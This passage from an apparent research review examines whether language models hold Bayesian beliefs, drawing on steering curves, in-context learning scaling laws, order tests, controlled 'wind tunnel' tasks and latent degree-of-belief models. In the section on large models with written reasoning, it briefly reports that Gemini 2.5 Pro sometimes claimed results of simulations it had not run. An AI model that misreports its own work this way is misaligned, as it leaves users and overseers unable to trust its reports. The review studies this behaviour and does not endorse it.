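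Berczi, Kim and colleagues found the same kind of curve in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They put harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers, into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. The probability that the model identified itself as Hitler followed the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, with a crossover at about six facts. The model's alignment score on unrelated questions also dropped from about 92 to about 53, which we would expect if the model had inferred whom it was supposed to be. With GPT-4.1, the probability levelled off at around 90%. The equation always approaches 100%, so it would need another parameter to describe that result.

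### The same curve without belief

Softmax turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If only two answers matter, with logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

e^(z₁)/(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)) = σ(z₁ − z₂)

When a model chooses between two answers, the probability of the first is a sigmoid of the difference between their logits, whatever the answers are about. If the logits are 5 and 3, the first answer has a probability of 88%. Any intervention that changes the difference at a steady rate will produce an S-shaped curve.

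Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what steering does in a simplified language model that has no beliefs in its description. The model represents each prompt as a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. After steering, the logits are

W(h + m·v) = Wh + m·Wv

where v is the steering vector. The second term doesn't depend on the prompt, so the effects of the prompt and of steering on the logits are additive. They proved that the probability of the concept towards which one steers rises with m along a sigmoidal curve. When they steered eleven real language models towards concepts such as joy and evil, the curves were mostly sigmoidal too.

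Both the S-shape and the additive rule can therefore come from a linear readout followed by softmax. The result of Bigelow and colleagues is still informative, because real models have many nonlinear layers between the point of steering and the logits. Any smooth response is almost straight if m is small enough, but the response they measured stayed close to a straight line over a useful range of m and for prompts of very different lengths. This is some evidence about how the later layers process the steering direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction stands for a belief, a habit of speech or a tendency to choose certain answers.

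The argument also doesn't explain the effect of the examples. Softmax turns a difference in logits into a probability, but it doesn't determine how that difference grows with N. Some process in the model must detect the pattern in the examples and use it, and Bayesian inference is still one possible description of that process.

Researchers expected roughly linear logits before anyone fitted this equation. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measures steering by the difference in logits because, without the softmax step, this difference should be closer to a linear function of the activations.

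The word "belief" is also open to question. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, used the same psychopathy questions with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and steered the same layers. They also found that log-odds rose in a nearly straight line for small m, but they called the quantity "preference". They got similar curves by gradually scaling up a change to the model's weights. Their equation usually fit with an R² above 0.95, though it has nine free parameters. Bigelow and colleagues could reply that a change in weights might alter a prior too, but then almost any method of making one answer more likely would count as changing a belief, and the curve alone would be no reason to prefer that description.

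### A changed prior or a changed response bias

A radiologist who is told that missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test will call more scans suspicious without believing that tumours have become more common. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is the amount of evidence someone requires before giving a particular answer. A higher prior and a lower criterion both make that answer more frequent without improving sensitivity.

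We can write the criterion as k and subtract it from the log-odds:

log prior odds + evidence − k

A curve of answers determines only the difference between the log prior odds and the criterion k. If b is −4, the log prior odds could be −4 with a criterion of 0, or −1 with a criterion of 3. More measurements of the curve would not distinguish these cases. Steering is ambiguous in the same way, because a·m could be an increase in the log prior odds, a decrease in k, or some of each.

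The design of the persona questions rules out the simplest response bias. A general preference for "Yes" would produce more of the persona's answers to half of the questions and fewer to the other half, so it would not explain a rise from almost none to almost all. But the model could still have become more likely to give the persona's answers, whether "Yes" or "No", without any change in the probability it assigns to the persona.

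Dong and colleagues found that steering can act this way. On a test of whether to call a tool or reply without one, steering made Mistral-Small-24B call the tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points. The model called the tool more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't have, so steering mainly changed the criterion. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that changed sensitivity by no more than 25%, so this doesn't show that steering always leaves sensitivity unchanged.

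They also separated the threshold for acting from a preference between answer words by reversing the question. For example, they asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant the model should act. If T is the threshold for acting and B is the preference for "No", the original question gives T + B and the reversed one gives T − B. Measured values of 3.5 and −3.5 would therefore mean that T is 0 and the whole effect is a preference for "No". Four of the 16 models came close to this pattern, and the other 12 remained reluctant to act even after correction for B.

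A real change in the prior should have a predictable size. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six language models whether German texts came from people or from AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated, which means odds of 1 to 4 or 4 to 1. If a model took the stated share as its prior, raising that share from 20% to 80% would multiply its odds that any given text was AI-generated by 16, which adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds.

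Before post-training, the further training that turns such models into assistants, the average rise was only 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards it was 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six models, and it varied considerably from text to text. It also depended on the prompt's wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the rise fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. Laubrock notes that post-training makes log-odds more extreme in general, which may account for part of the increase. Still, stating prior probabilities did not change these models' log-odds by the amount that a changed prior would. Bigelow and colleagues could not make a similar check because they chose a and b to match the answers, so a shift of any size would have fitted.

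### Why the evidence needs a discount

If examples provide independent evidence of equal strength, their log likelihood ratios add up. Ten examples should then count ten times as much as one, so α should be 0. In a simulation from *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), where the probabilities were known, the evidence for the correct task over a rival grew in proportion to the number of examples.

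With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds, the sixteenth adds 0.13 and the hundredth adds 0.05. This decline could have a good Bayesian reason, since the hundredth example adds little new information if many of the persona questions are alike. But it could also come from attention that spreads more thinly over a longer prompt, as in Xiang's experiments, or from something else in the network. Bigelow and colleagues fitted α to the data, so it makes the simple Bayesian model match the measured behaviour without explaining why the two differed.

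The discount takes its form from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which uses a power law to describe how a network's loss falls over many training updates. The derivation applies this to examples in a prompt by assuming that the model's loss on the Nth example, −log p, falls towards its minimum as N^(−α). With α = 0.5, four times as many examples should then halve the loss. But under the final equation, −log p in the worked example falls from 0.69 after 16 examples to 0.018 after 64, a factor of about 38. The derivation's assumption therefore conflicts with its result, and γN^(1−α) is better understood as a flexible description of the data than as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

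### Averages and other limits

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than individual results. They compare this with groups of people, whose average judgement can be close to optimal when individual judgements are not. But averaging can also hide abrupt changes, as it did for the subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model switches to the persona all at once, at a number of examples that depends on the sequence. If the values of √N at which it switches follow a roughly bell-shaped logistic distribution, centred on 4 with a scale of 1, the average is exactly σ(√N − 4). The value of γ would then measure how much the switching point varies between sequences, not how much evidence each example provides.

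The effect of steering also varies between questions. According to the equation, adding the same vector should shift the log-odds by the same amount every time. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied this method of steering to 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. It worked on average, but the log-odds moved in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. An average shift of 1 could therefore consist of a shift of 2 on two thirds of the questions and −1 on the rest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction represents poorly. These studies used different questions and an older model, so the proportion may be lower for the personas, but we can't tell from the average curve.

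The equation holds only for a limited range of steering, which in Llama-3.1-8B was about −3 to 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such steering takes the activations outside the region where their theory applies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Transformers rescale their activations before calculating the logits, so when steering is very strong, the steering vector outweighs everything else and the answer no longer depends on the prompt. This explains why the examples stop mattering, but not why the probability approaches 50%.

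Steering also had a clear effect in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the belief in a nonlinear way, that it may not represent the concept, or that their method may have failed to find the right vector. All three explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. No steering result would count against belief if success is evidence of a linear belief and failure is evidence of a nonlinear one.

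Some of the same researchers have since written that "we lack a mechanistic account of how these beliefs are encoded" and updated (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026). They had Llama-3.2 generate numbers after seeing samples from a bell-shaped distribution, and found that its internal representations of the average and spread lay along curved surfaces. A straight steering vector can only approximate movement along a curve, which may be why the equation works over a limited range.

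### Experiments that could decide

A stricter test of the equation would fit it to much less of the data. Researchers could estimate b, γ and α from prompts without steering, and a from steering without examples. They could then predict the results for every combination of examples and steering without changing a parameter, much as Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the nerve impulse from measurements at fixed voltages. Accurate predictions would strengthen the case for the additive rule, but they would not distinguish belief from a linear readout.

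To do that, researchers would have to test whether the examples work through the steering direction. In the worked example, going from 9 examples to 16 raises the log-odds by 1, the same as steering with m = 1. If both change the same internal belief, the seven extra examples should also move the activations about as far along the steering vector as steering does. Undoing that movement should cancel the extra examples' effect. If the effect remained, it would have to come from another route, and the shared equation would describe two processes that stay separate until the model's output.

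Laubrock used a related method, activation patching, to separate what a model represents from how it uses that representation to answer. After training, one model, Apertus, could barely distinguish human summaries from AI-written ones, and its sensitivity fell from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock then copied activations from the original model into the trained one at a middle layer. Copying the activations for the summary made little difference (−0.11), but copying those for the question after it restored sensitivity to 0.41. At that depth, training had changed how the model used the information but not the information itself. Researchers could copy activations between steered and unsteered runs to test whether steering changes how the model represents the persona or only how it answers the final question.

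If steering changes a belief about the persona, it should also affect essays, advice and decisions that don't offer the persona's answer as one of two options. In a similar experiment, Dong and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate its steered version and another to imitate a version with a simple bias towards "Yes". In both models they tried, the first copy became readier to act than the second on two tests that didn't require a yes/no answer. But in one of them, Qwen3-8B, the bias towards "Yes" alone produced between half and three quarters of the effect.

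Finally, the persona experiments used only examples that fitted the persona, so they did not test how the models weigh evidence for and against it. Direct tests of Bayesian updating need prompts with evidence that conflicts or varies in strength, so that Bayes' rule specifies how far the log-odds should move before anyone fits a curve.

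## Tests of whether language models update as Bayesians

A formula derived from Bayes' rule can fit a language model's answers closely, as the combined equation for prompts and steering did, but a close fit does not show that the model updates as a Bayesian. Researchers have therefore also looked for behaviour that violates Bayes' rule, and built tasks for which they know exactly what the rule requires.

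### Two formulas for one curve

A language model usually predicts the next example in a prompt better when the prompt already contains more examples. Researchers had described this improvement with power laws of the form C·n^(−α) + F, where n is the number of examples and F is the level the curve approaches. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived an alternative from Bayes' rule.

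They assume that the examples could come from any of several tasks. Each task has a prior probability ρ and gives each example a probability P. After n similar examples, Bayes' rule weights each task in proportion to ρ·Pⁿ, and the probability of the next example is the weighted average of the P's. With two tasks, this is

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(kn) + ρ₂P₂^(kn))

The efficiency k lets an example count for more or less than one full update. Suppose k is 1 and the right task has a prior of 2%. The right task gives each example a probability of 80%, and the wrong task gives it 40%. Each example then doubles the odds of the right task. The probability of the next example starts at 41% and rises to 46% after three examples, 63% after six and 78% after ten.

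Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven Gemma and Llama models and on small transformers they had trained on artificial sequences. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability.

| Formula | Small models, all data fitted | Small models, forecast from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
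| Logistic in log n | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian formula forecast best on the artificial data, but all four formulas fit almost equally well. For this reason, Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The Bayesian formula adds parameters whose meaning researchers can check. The artificial sequences came from five sources that were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. The efficiency rose with longer examples, which are more informative, but the fitted priors also became closer to equal. A prior describes the model before it has seen any examples, so their length shouldn't affect it, and the fitted number must partly reflect something else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fits suggested that instruction tuning had lowered the prior for unwanted behaviours, though enough examples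 could still bring them back.

The two-task formula can also be written without any reference to Bayes:

p(n) = P₂ + (P₁ − P₂)·σ(log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + kn·log(P₁/P₂))

This is a sigmoid between the levels P₂ and P₁. As with the persona curves, a process without beliefs could produce it, and log(ρ₁/ρ₂) would then be just the curve's starting point.

### What Bayesian updating forbids

Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next toss is heads. This probability is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head and 1/3 after one tail. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the expected next prediction is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, which is 1/2 again. The expected next prediction equals the present one because someone who expected their prediction to rise should already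 have raised it. This is called the martingale property.

The order of the tosses shouldn't matter either. Under this rule, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and so do the other two orders. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats a sequence as exchangeable only if its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. A test of order therefore covers every possible prior, so researchers don't have to choose one to match the answers.

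The martingale property is easier to satisfy. For example, a rule could start with a 0.5 probability of heads and move a tenth of the way towards 1 after each heads and towards 0 after each tails. The first toss takes it to 0.55 or 0.45, which average 0.5. At every later step, the average of the two possible next values, weighted by the rule's own probabilities, also equals the current value. So the rule has the martingale property. But heads then tails leads to 0.495, while tails then heads leads to 0.505, so the rule gives recent tosses more weight than a Bayesian who thinks order is irrelevant would.

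### Failures in large models, and a reply

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied such tests to models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 coin tosses in the prompt and had it generate 25 or 100 more. If a model is Bayesian, the tosses it generates should not, on average, drift towards heads or tails. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more fell outside it when they generated 100. When the data were numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions under other settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

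Long continuations are a demanding test because small faults accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss ones. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers for this reason.

A failure also has more than one possible explanation. Someone who suspects that the coin is changing should give recent tosses more weight, and Bayes' rule allows this. Any model that predicts one token at a time implies a probability for every possible sequence, and its later predictions follow exactly from those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Every language model is trivially Bayesian in this sense, so testing whether one is Bayesian is informative only when researchers specify what the model should assume about the data. Falck and colleagues assumed that order is irrelevant, which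 was true of their coin tosses, but the models had to infer it.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that the order of examples changes models' predictions and measured how much this adds to their loss in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and a model predicts 60% for one order of the examples and 40% for the other. The average of its predictions is right, but each prediction has an expected loss of 1.029 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the correct prediction. Chlon and colleagues proved that the excess loss from using a single order always equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for not averaging. In this example, the averaged prediction has no excess loss and the penalty is 0.029 bits.

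After 256 coin tosses, the excess log loss was 0.020 bits per toss for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. To prevent infinite losses, Chlon and colleagues had given an even guess 1% of the weight in each prediction. On a task of predicting numbers from a linear relationship, Qwen2.5-7B's excess was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100.

The coin results don't by themselves distinguish Bayesian updating from counting. If 160 of the 256 tosses are heads, the Bayesian rule gives 62.4% and the raw frequency is 62.5%. Chlon and colleagues also examined short sequences, where the two differ greatly because, for example, the raw frequency gives heads a probability of 100% after a single head. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, by the largest margin when there were few examples. This rules out simple counting, but a program that adds one imaginary head and one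 imaginary tail to its counts would produce the Bayesian rule's (h + 1)/(n + 2) exactly, without representing any possible biases of the coin.

### Small networks that memorise or generalise

Training can push networks towards Bayesian predictions. If each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, a network minimises its average loss by giving every continuation the probability Bayes' rule assigns it. A network that learns such a mixture of tasks well enough must therefore match Bayes' rule on it, whatever steps it uses.

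*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes small transformers trained on three such mixtures. In the simplest, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network must predict the next ball. A memorising Bayesian predictor considers only those D urns, while a generalising one considers every possible urn. Suppose the only two training urns contain 20% and 80% red balls, and six of the first ten balls are red. The memorising predictor gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red, because the 80% urn is now 16 times as likely as the 20% urn. The generalising predictor gives 7/12, or 58%.

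The transformers' predictions moved between these two predictors, depending on the number of tasks and the amount of training. The researchers modelled the output as a weighted average, in which the log-odds of memorising are

γN^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the reduction in loss from memorising. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimated this complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.

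With three free parameters for each setting, the equation predicted the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 in a regression task and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also predicted that the training time before a network switches from generalising to memorising would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and all but the last two measured times agreed. This is better evidence than the fit alone, but it comes only from the networks' outputs. Both a network that contained two predictors and averaged them and one that gradually changed a single calculation would give these results.

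### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses "Bayesian wind tunnels", controlled tests in which the correct probabilities are known at every step and there are too many possible tasks for a network to memorise.

In one task, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. The correct prediction for a new input gives an equal chance to every output that has not yet appeared. Its uncertainty is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, for the first input and 1 bit when only two outputs remain. Another task uses hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and produce a symbol in each. The network receives the probabilities for a new five-state model and must revise its predictions as the symbols arrive. The table gives the average error, in bits, in the uncertainty of networks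 of roughly comparable size.

| Network | Secret code | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence step by step with a fixed-size memory. The multilayer perceptron receives the whole sequence at once but has no special mechanism for relating its positions. Transformers tuned for each task did even better, with errors of 0.003 bits on the code and 0.000075 on the hidden Markov models. A network could have the right amount of uncertainty but assign too much probability to the wrong outcomes, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely.

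The secret code is the weaker test of Bayesian inference, because a network can solve it by excluding the outputs already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest, without weighing the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The hidden Markov models have no such obvious shortcut. After training on sequences of 20 symbols, the transformer's error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. These errors are small compared with the perceptron's and grew smoothly, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence of a general step-by-step algorithm. But an exact algorithm would not become hundreds of times less accurate on longer sequences, so the network has probably learned a good approximation.

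They also examined the networks' internals. In the secret-code transformer, removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In a hidden Markov transformer with attention disabled in the top two layers, the error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, so attention in those layers is essential for longer sequences. Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, each corresponding to a different most likely hidden state.

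The clusters are the most direct sign that the networks represent the probabilities, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report changing a network's position among the clusters to see whether its predictions would change accordingly. The removals show which parts are necessary for the calculation, but not that those parts hold probabilities, since almost any damage to such an accurate network could raise its tiny error tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues describe their central result as a statement about the function that the network computes.

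### Large models with and without written reasoning

General-purpose language models have no such specialised training, and many can now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much writing out the reasoning helps.

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' stated probabilities were consistent. If someone gives one team a 60% chance of winning and its only opponent 50%, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, which is possible only when the probabilities break the basic rules. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one of 30. A probability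 stated in one conversation is therefore a poor guide to a lasting belief that the model would express in another.

They then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model every probability it needed, and the model had to revise its probabilities for the classes after each result. Without written reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the correct answers within a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. The models also chose the experiments, and by the end they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did.

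The three models that supported written reasoning came close to the correct probabilities when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetical. A harder version of the test required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but sometimes reported the results of simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the ideal.

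These results show that a model can work through Bayes' rule in writing. They do not support the claim that models update this way whenever they read examples, since the same models failed when they had to answer immediately. Stronger models existed by late 2026, and some may do better without written reasoning.

A model can also match Bayes' rule closely because the test is easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the probabilities reported by GPT-4o and Claude with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Both models were fairly accurate, but in one experiment 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the correct answer 100% whatever the prior, so such cases hardly test how a model combines its prior with the evidence.

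### Changing how reliable the evidence is

People who estimate lengths or durations tend to shift their answers towards the middle of the range they have seen. A Bayesian should do this when the evidence is uncertain, by combining the measurement x with an expected value μ:

estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·μ

The equation is a straight line in x, so any habit of avoiding extreme answers would fit it equally well. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) therefore tested whether the fitted weights changed in the right direction when conditions changed. Blurring an image, for example, should make a Bayesian rely less on x and more on μ.

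They made five such changes in each of three tasks and gave a model one point whenever the weight on μ rose or stayed the same, and subtracted one when it fell. The more accurate of the nine models generally scored higher. The score is fairly lenient, because it ignores how much the weight moved and counts no movement as a success. One of the five changes was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer, so a good result there may only show that the model followed instructions.

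Bayesian theory makes a more precise prediction when a model has both text and an image. A Bayesian weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so if estimates from the image have four times the variance of those from the text, the text should get 80% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at judging distances in a maze from text alone, but it gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama 4 Maverick was more accurate than the optimal weighted average of its separate estimates, so it must have combined them in some other way. Ma and colleagues would have missed both results if they had measured only accuracy, but they acknowledge that their evidence is purely behavioural.

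### A model trained to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing belief in the representational sense. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's preferences for price, duration, number of stops and departure time stay fixed, so the assistant can infer them.

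One study compared two versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had trained, one to imitate an ideal Bayesian's recommendations and the other to predict the user's actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version.

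Tsvilodub and colleagues could estimate the Bayesian probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, and the estimates were more accurate for the model trained on Bayesian answers. They then replaced part of the activations with a typical pattern for a particular preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. The model trained on Bayesian answers scored 0.77 at predicting when and how the recommendation should change, and the other scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Random changes of the same size had little effect. They could still read the preferences from activations in the upper layers, but altering those activations no longer changed the recommendation.

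When the researchers used the decoded probabilities to calculate exactly which flight was best, agreement with the ideal Bayesian rose by two percentage points for the model trained on Bayesian answers and by nine for the other model. That model therefore contained useful information that it did not fully use.

This is good evidence that the first model has internal states that represent the user's preferences and help cause its recommendations. It does not show that the model revises them one round at a time. Changing a single layer at a single token had no effect, so the information seems to be spread out. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when attention was restricted so that information could pass only from each round to the next. It fell to 68% when the model could gather evidence from all the rounds at once but could not pass it along. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is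 not fully a Bayesian decision maker.

The evidence supports claims about particular models, tasks and ways of answering better than a general claim about language models. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge that language models' internal updating is not generally Bayesian, and propose that a separate program track the probabilities when AI agents make decisions. That advice is compatible with the wind-tunnel results, because those networks were trained on one narrow task in which Bayesian predictions were rewarded. Accurate probabilities also would not show whether a model has beliefs. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that they do not show how a learner came to understand a claim, or whether it accepts the claim or merely reasons with it.

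## Degrees of belief inferred from many answers

The tests in the previous section compared a model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule requires. A model that fails these tests because it revises its beliefs badly could still have a fairly definite degree of belief about each case. If it does have one, its answers to different questions about the same case should be consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by inferring one number from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the rest.

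### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used cases from three domains, each with a true-or-false unknown. In the first, the model reads a patient's age, medical history and other details from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether one condition will produce a higher average result than the other.

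They took 500 cases from each domain and asked 16 questions about each case. Three questions ask how likely the unknown is to be true, with the answer given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice of probability ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no guidance, four state a probability above which the model should act, four state how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and four offer a bet. The last three types imply matching thresholds. For example, a bet that gains 9 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability is above 10%, and the same threshold applies if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

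The inferred number, z, lies between 0 and 1. It is a latent variable that Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision,

logit P = a + b·logit(z)

where P is the probability that the model acts and logit means log-odds. The constants a and b differ between questions but not between cases, and b must be positive. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −a/b, so this ratio sets its threshold, while b sets how sharply its behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 10%, the equation gives:

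| Degree of belief z | P if b = 0.5 | P if b = 2 | P if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 84% | over 99.9% |

This is a latent trait model like those used for mental tests, with cases in place of examinees and prompts in place of test questions. The decisions alone would not fix the scale of z, so Smolin and Wilder assumed that the AI model's numerical probability equals z on average. They estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others.

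### How well the number predicts

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and the 13 decisions to predict the three answers. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 by chance. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures.

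These figures come from a harder test than the correlation of 0.98 for the persona curves, although they look less impressive. Smolin and Wilder predicted single answers, whereas Bigelow and colleagues predicted averages over 100 sequences of examples. The predictions could also plausibly have failed, because Filbry and colleagues had found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations usually broke the basic rules of probability. The two findings are compatible, because answers that give one team a 60% chance of winning and its only opponent 50% could be noisy reports of underlying beliefs of 55% and 45%.

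A stricter test used the threshold stated or implied in the prompt, τ:

logit P = a + b·[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here a and b are the same for every version of the decision. Smolin and Wilder could therefore, for example, fit them to the stated thresholds and costs and then predict the model's bets without seeing any of them. They also fitted a and b on two domains and predicted the third, and finally made predictions where both the domain and the version differed from those used in the fit. For the most capable models, R² was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

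The weaker models' thresholds help to explain this loss. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs or probabilities. Their answers still rose with z, so an observer who had seen how a model responded to each kind of question could make some use of its answers, but one who assumed that the model applied the stated odds would do worse. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were much closer to the instructed ones.

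For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This makes it a convenient measure of z, but doesn't show what z is.

### Why the response curves need restrictions

Smolin and Wilder point out that a single real number can encode any behaviour if the response functions are flexible enough. If we write each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0 after a binary point, then z = 0.1011 encodes yes, no, yes, yes, and the response function for each question picks out one digit. Thirteen decisions allow 8,192 patterns, each with its own z, so such a number would exist even for a model that answered at random.

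Predicting held-out answers gives some protection, because the known digits of a random sequence carry no information about the missing ones. But it isn't enough. Suppose a model accepted bets on kidney disease only when it called the disease very likely or very unlikely. Flexible functions could learn this pattern and predict the bets, but z would then encode the pattern rather than a degree of belief.

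For this reason, Smolin and Wilder require that a higher z make each action more likely. Four of the prompts tell the model to act above 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, respectively. If the thresholds are sharp and z is 15%, the model should act on the first two prompts but not the other two. Only five of the 16 possible patterns of answers fit some value of z, and a model that acted at 20% but not at 10% would contradict the theory. For all 13 decisions, sharp thresholds allow at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns. Real answers are noisy, so other patterns can occur, but they are less likely under the equation.

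The equation also requires that, once we know z, one of a model's answers gives no further help in predicting another. Smolin and Wilder checked a related requirement using the true outcomes. If patients with the same z were more likely to have kidney disease when the model chose to screen them, the decision would reflect information that z leaves out. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% on their scale, which adjusts for how common the outcome is.

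They then relaxed the equation in two ways. One version replaced the straight line in log-odds with a line that could bend but still had to rise. The other gave each case a second latent number. Predictive performance stayed nearly identical across all 27 combinations of model and domain. A second number would have helped if, for instance, a model had put more weight on avoiding missed disease in young patients than in old ones, because its decisions would then have varied together in a way that its likelihood answers did not. One number per case was enough here, though all 16 questions concerned the same unknown.

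### Belief as successful interpretation

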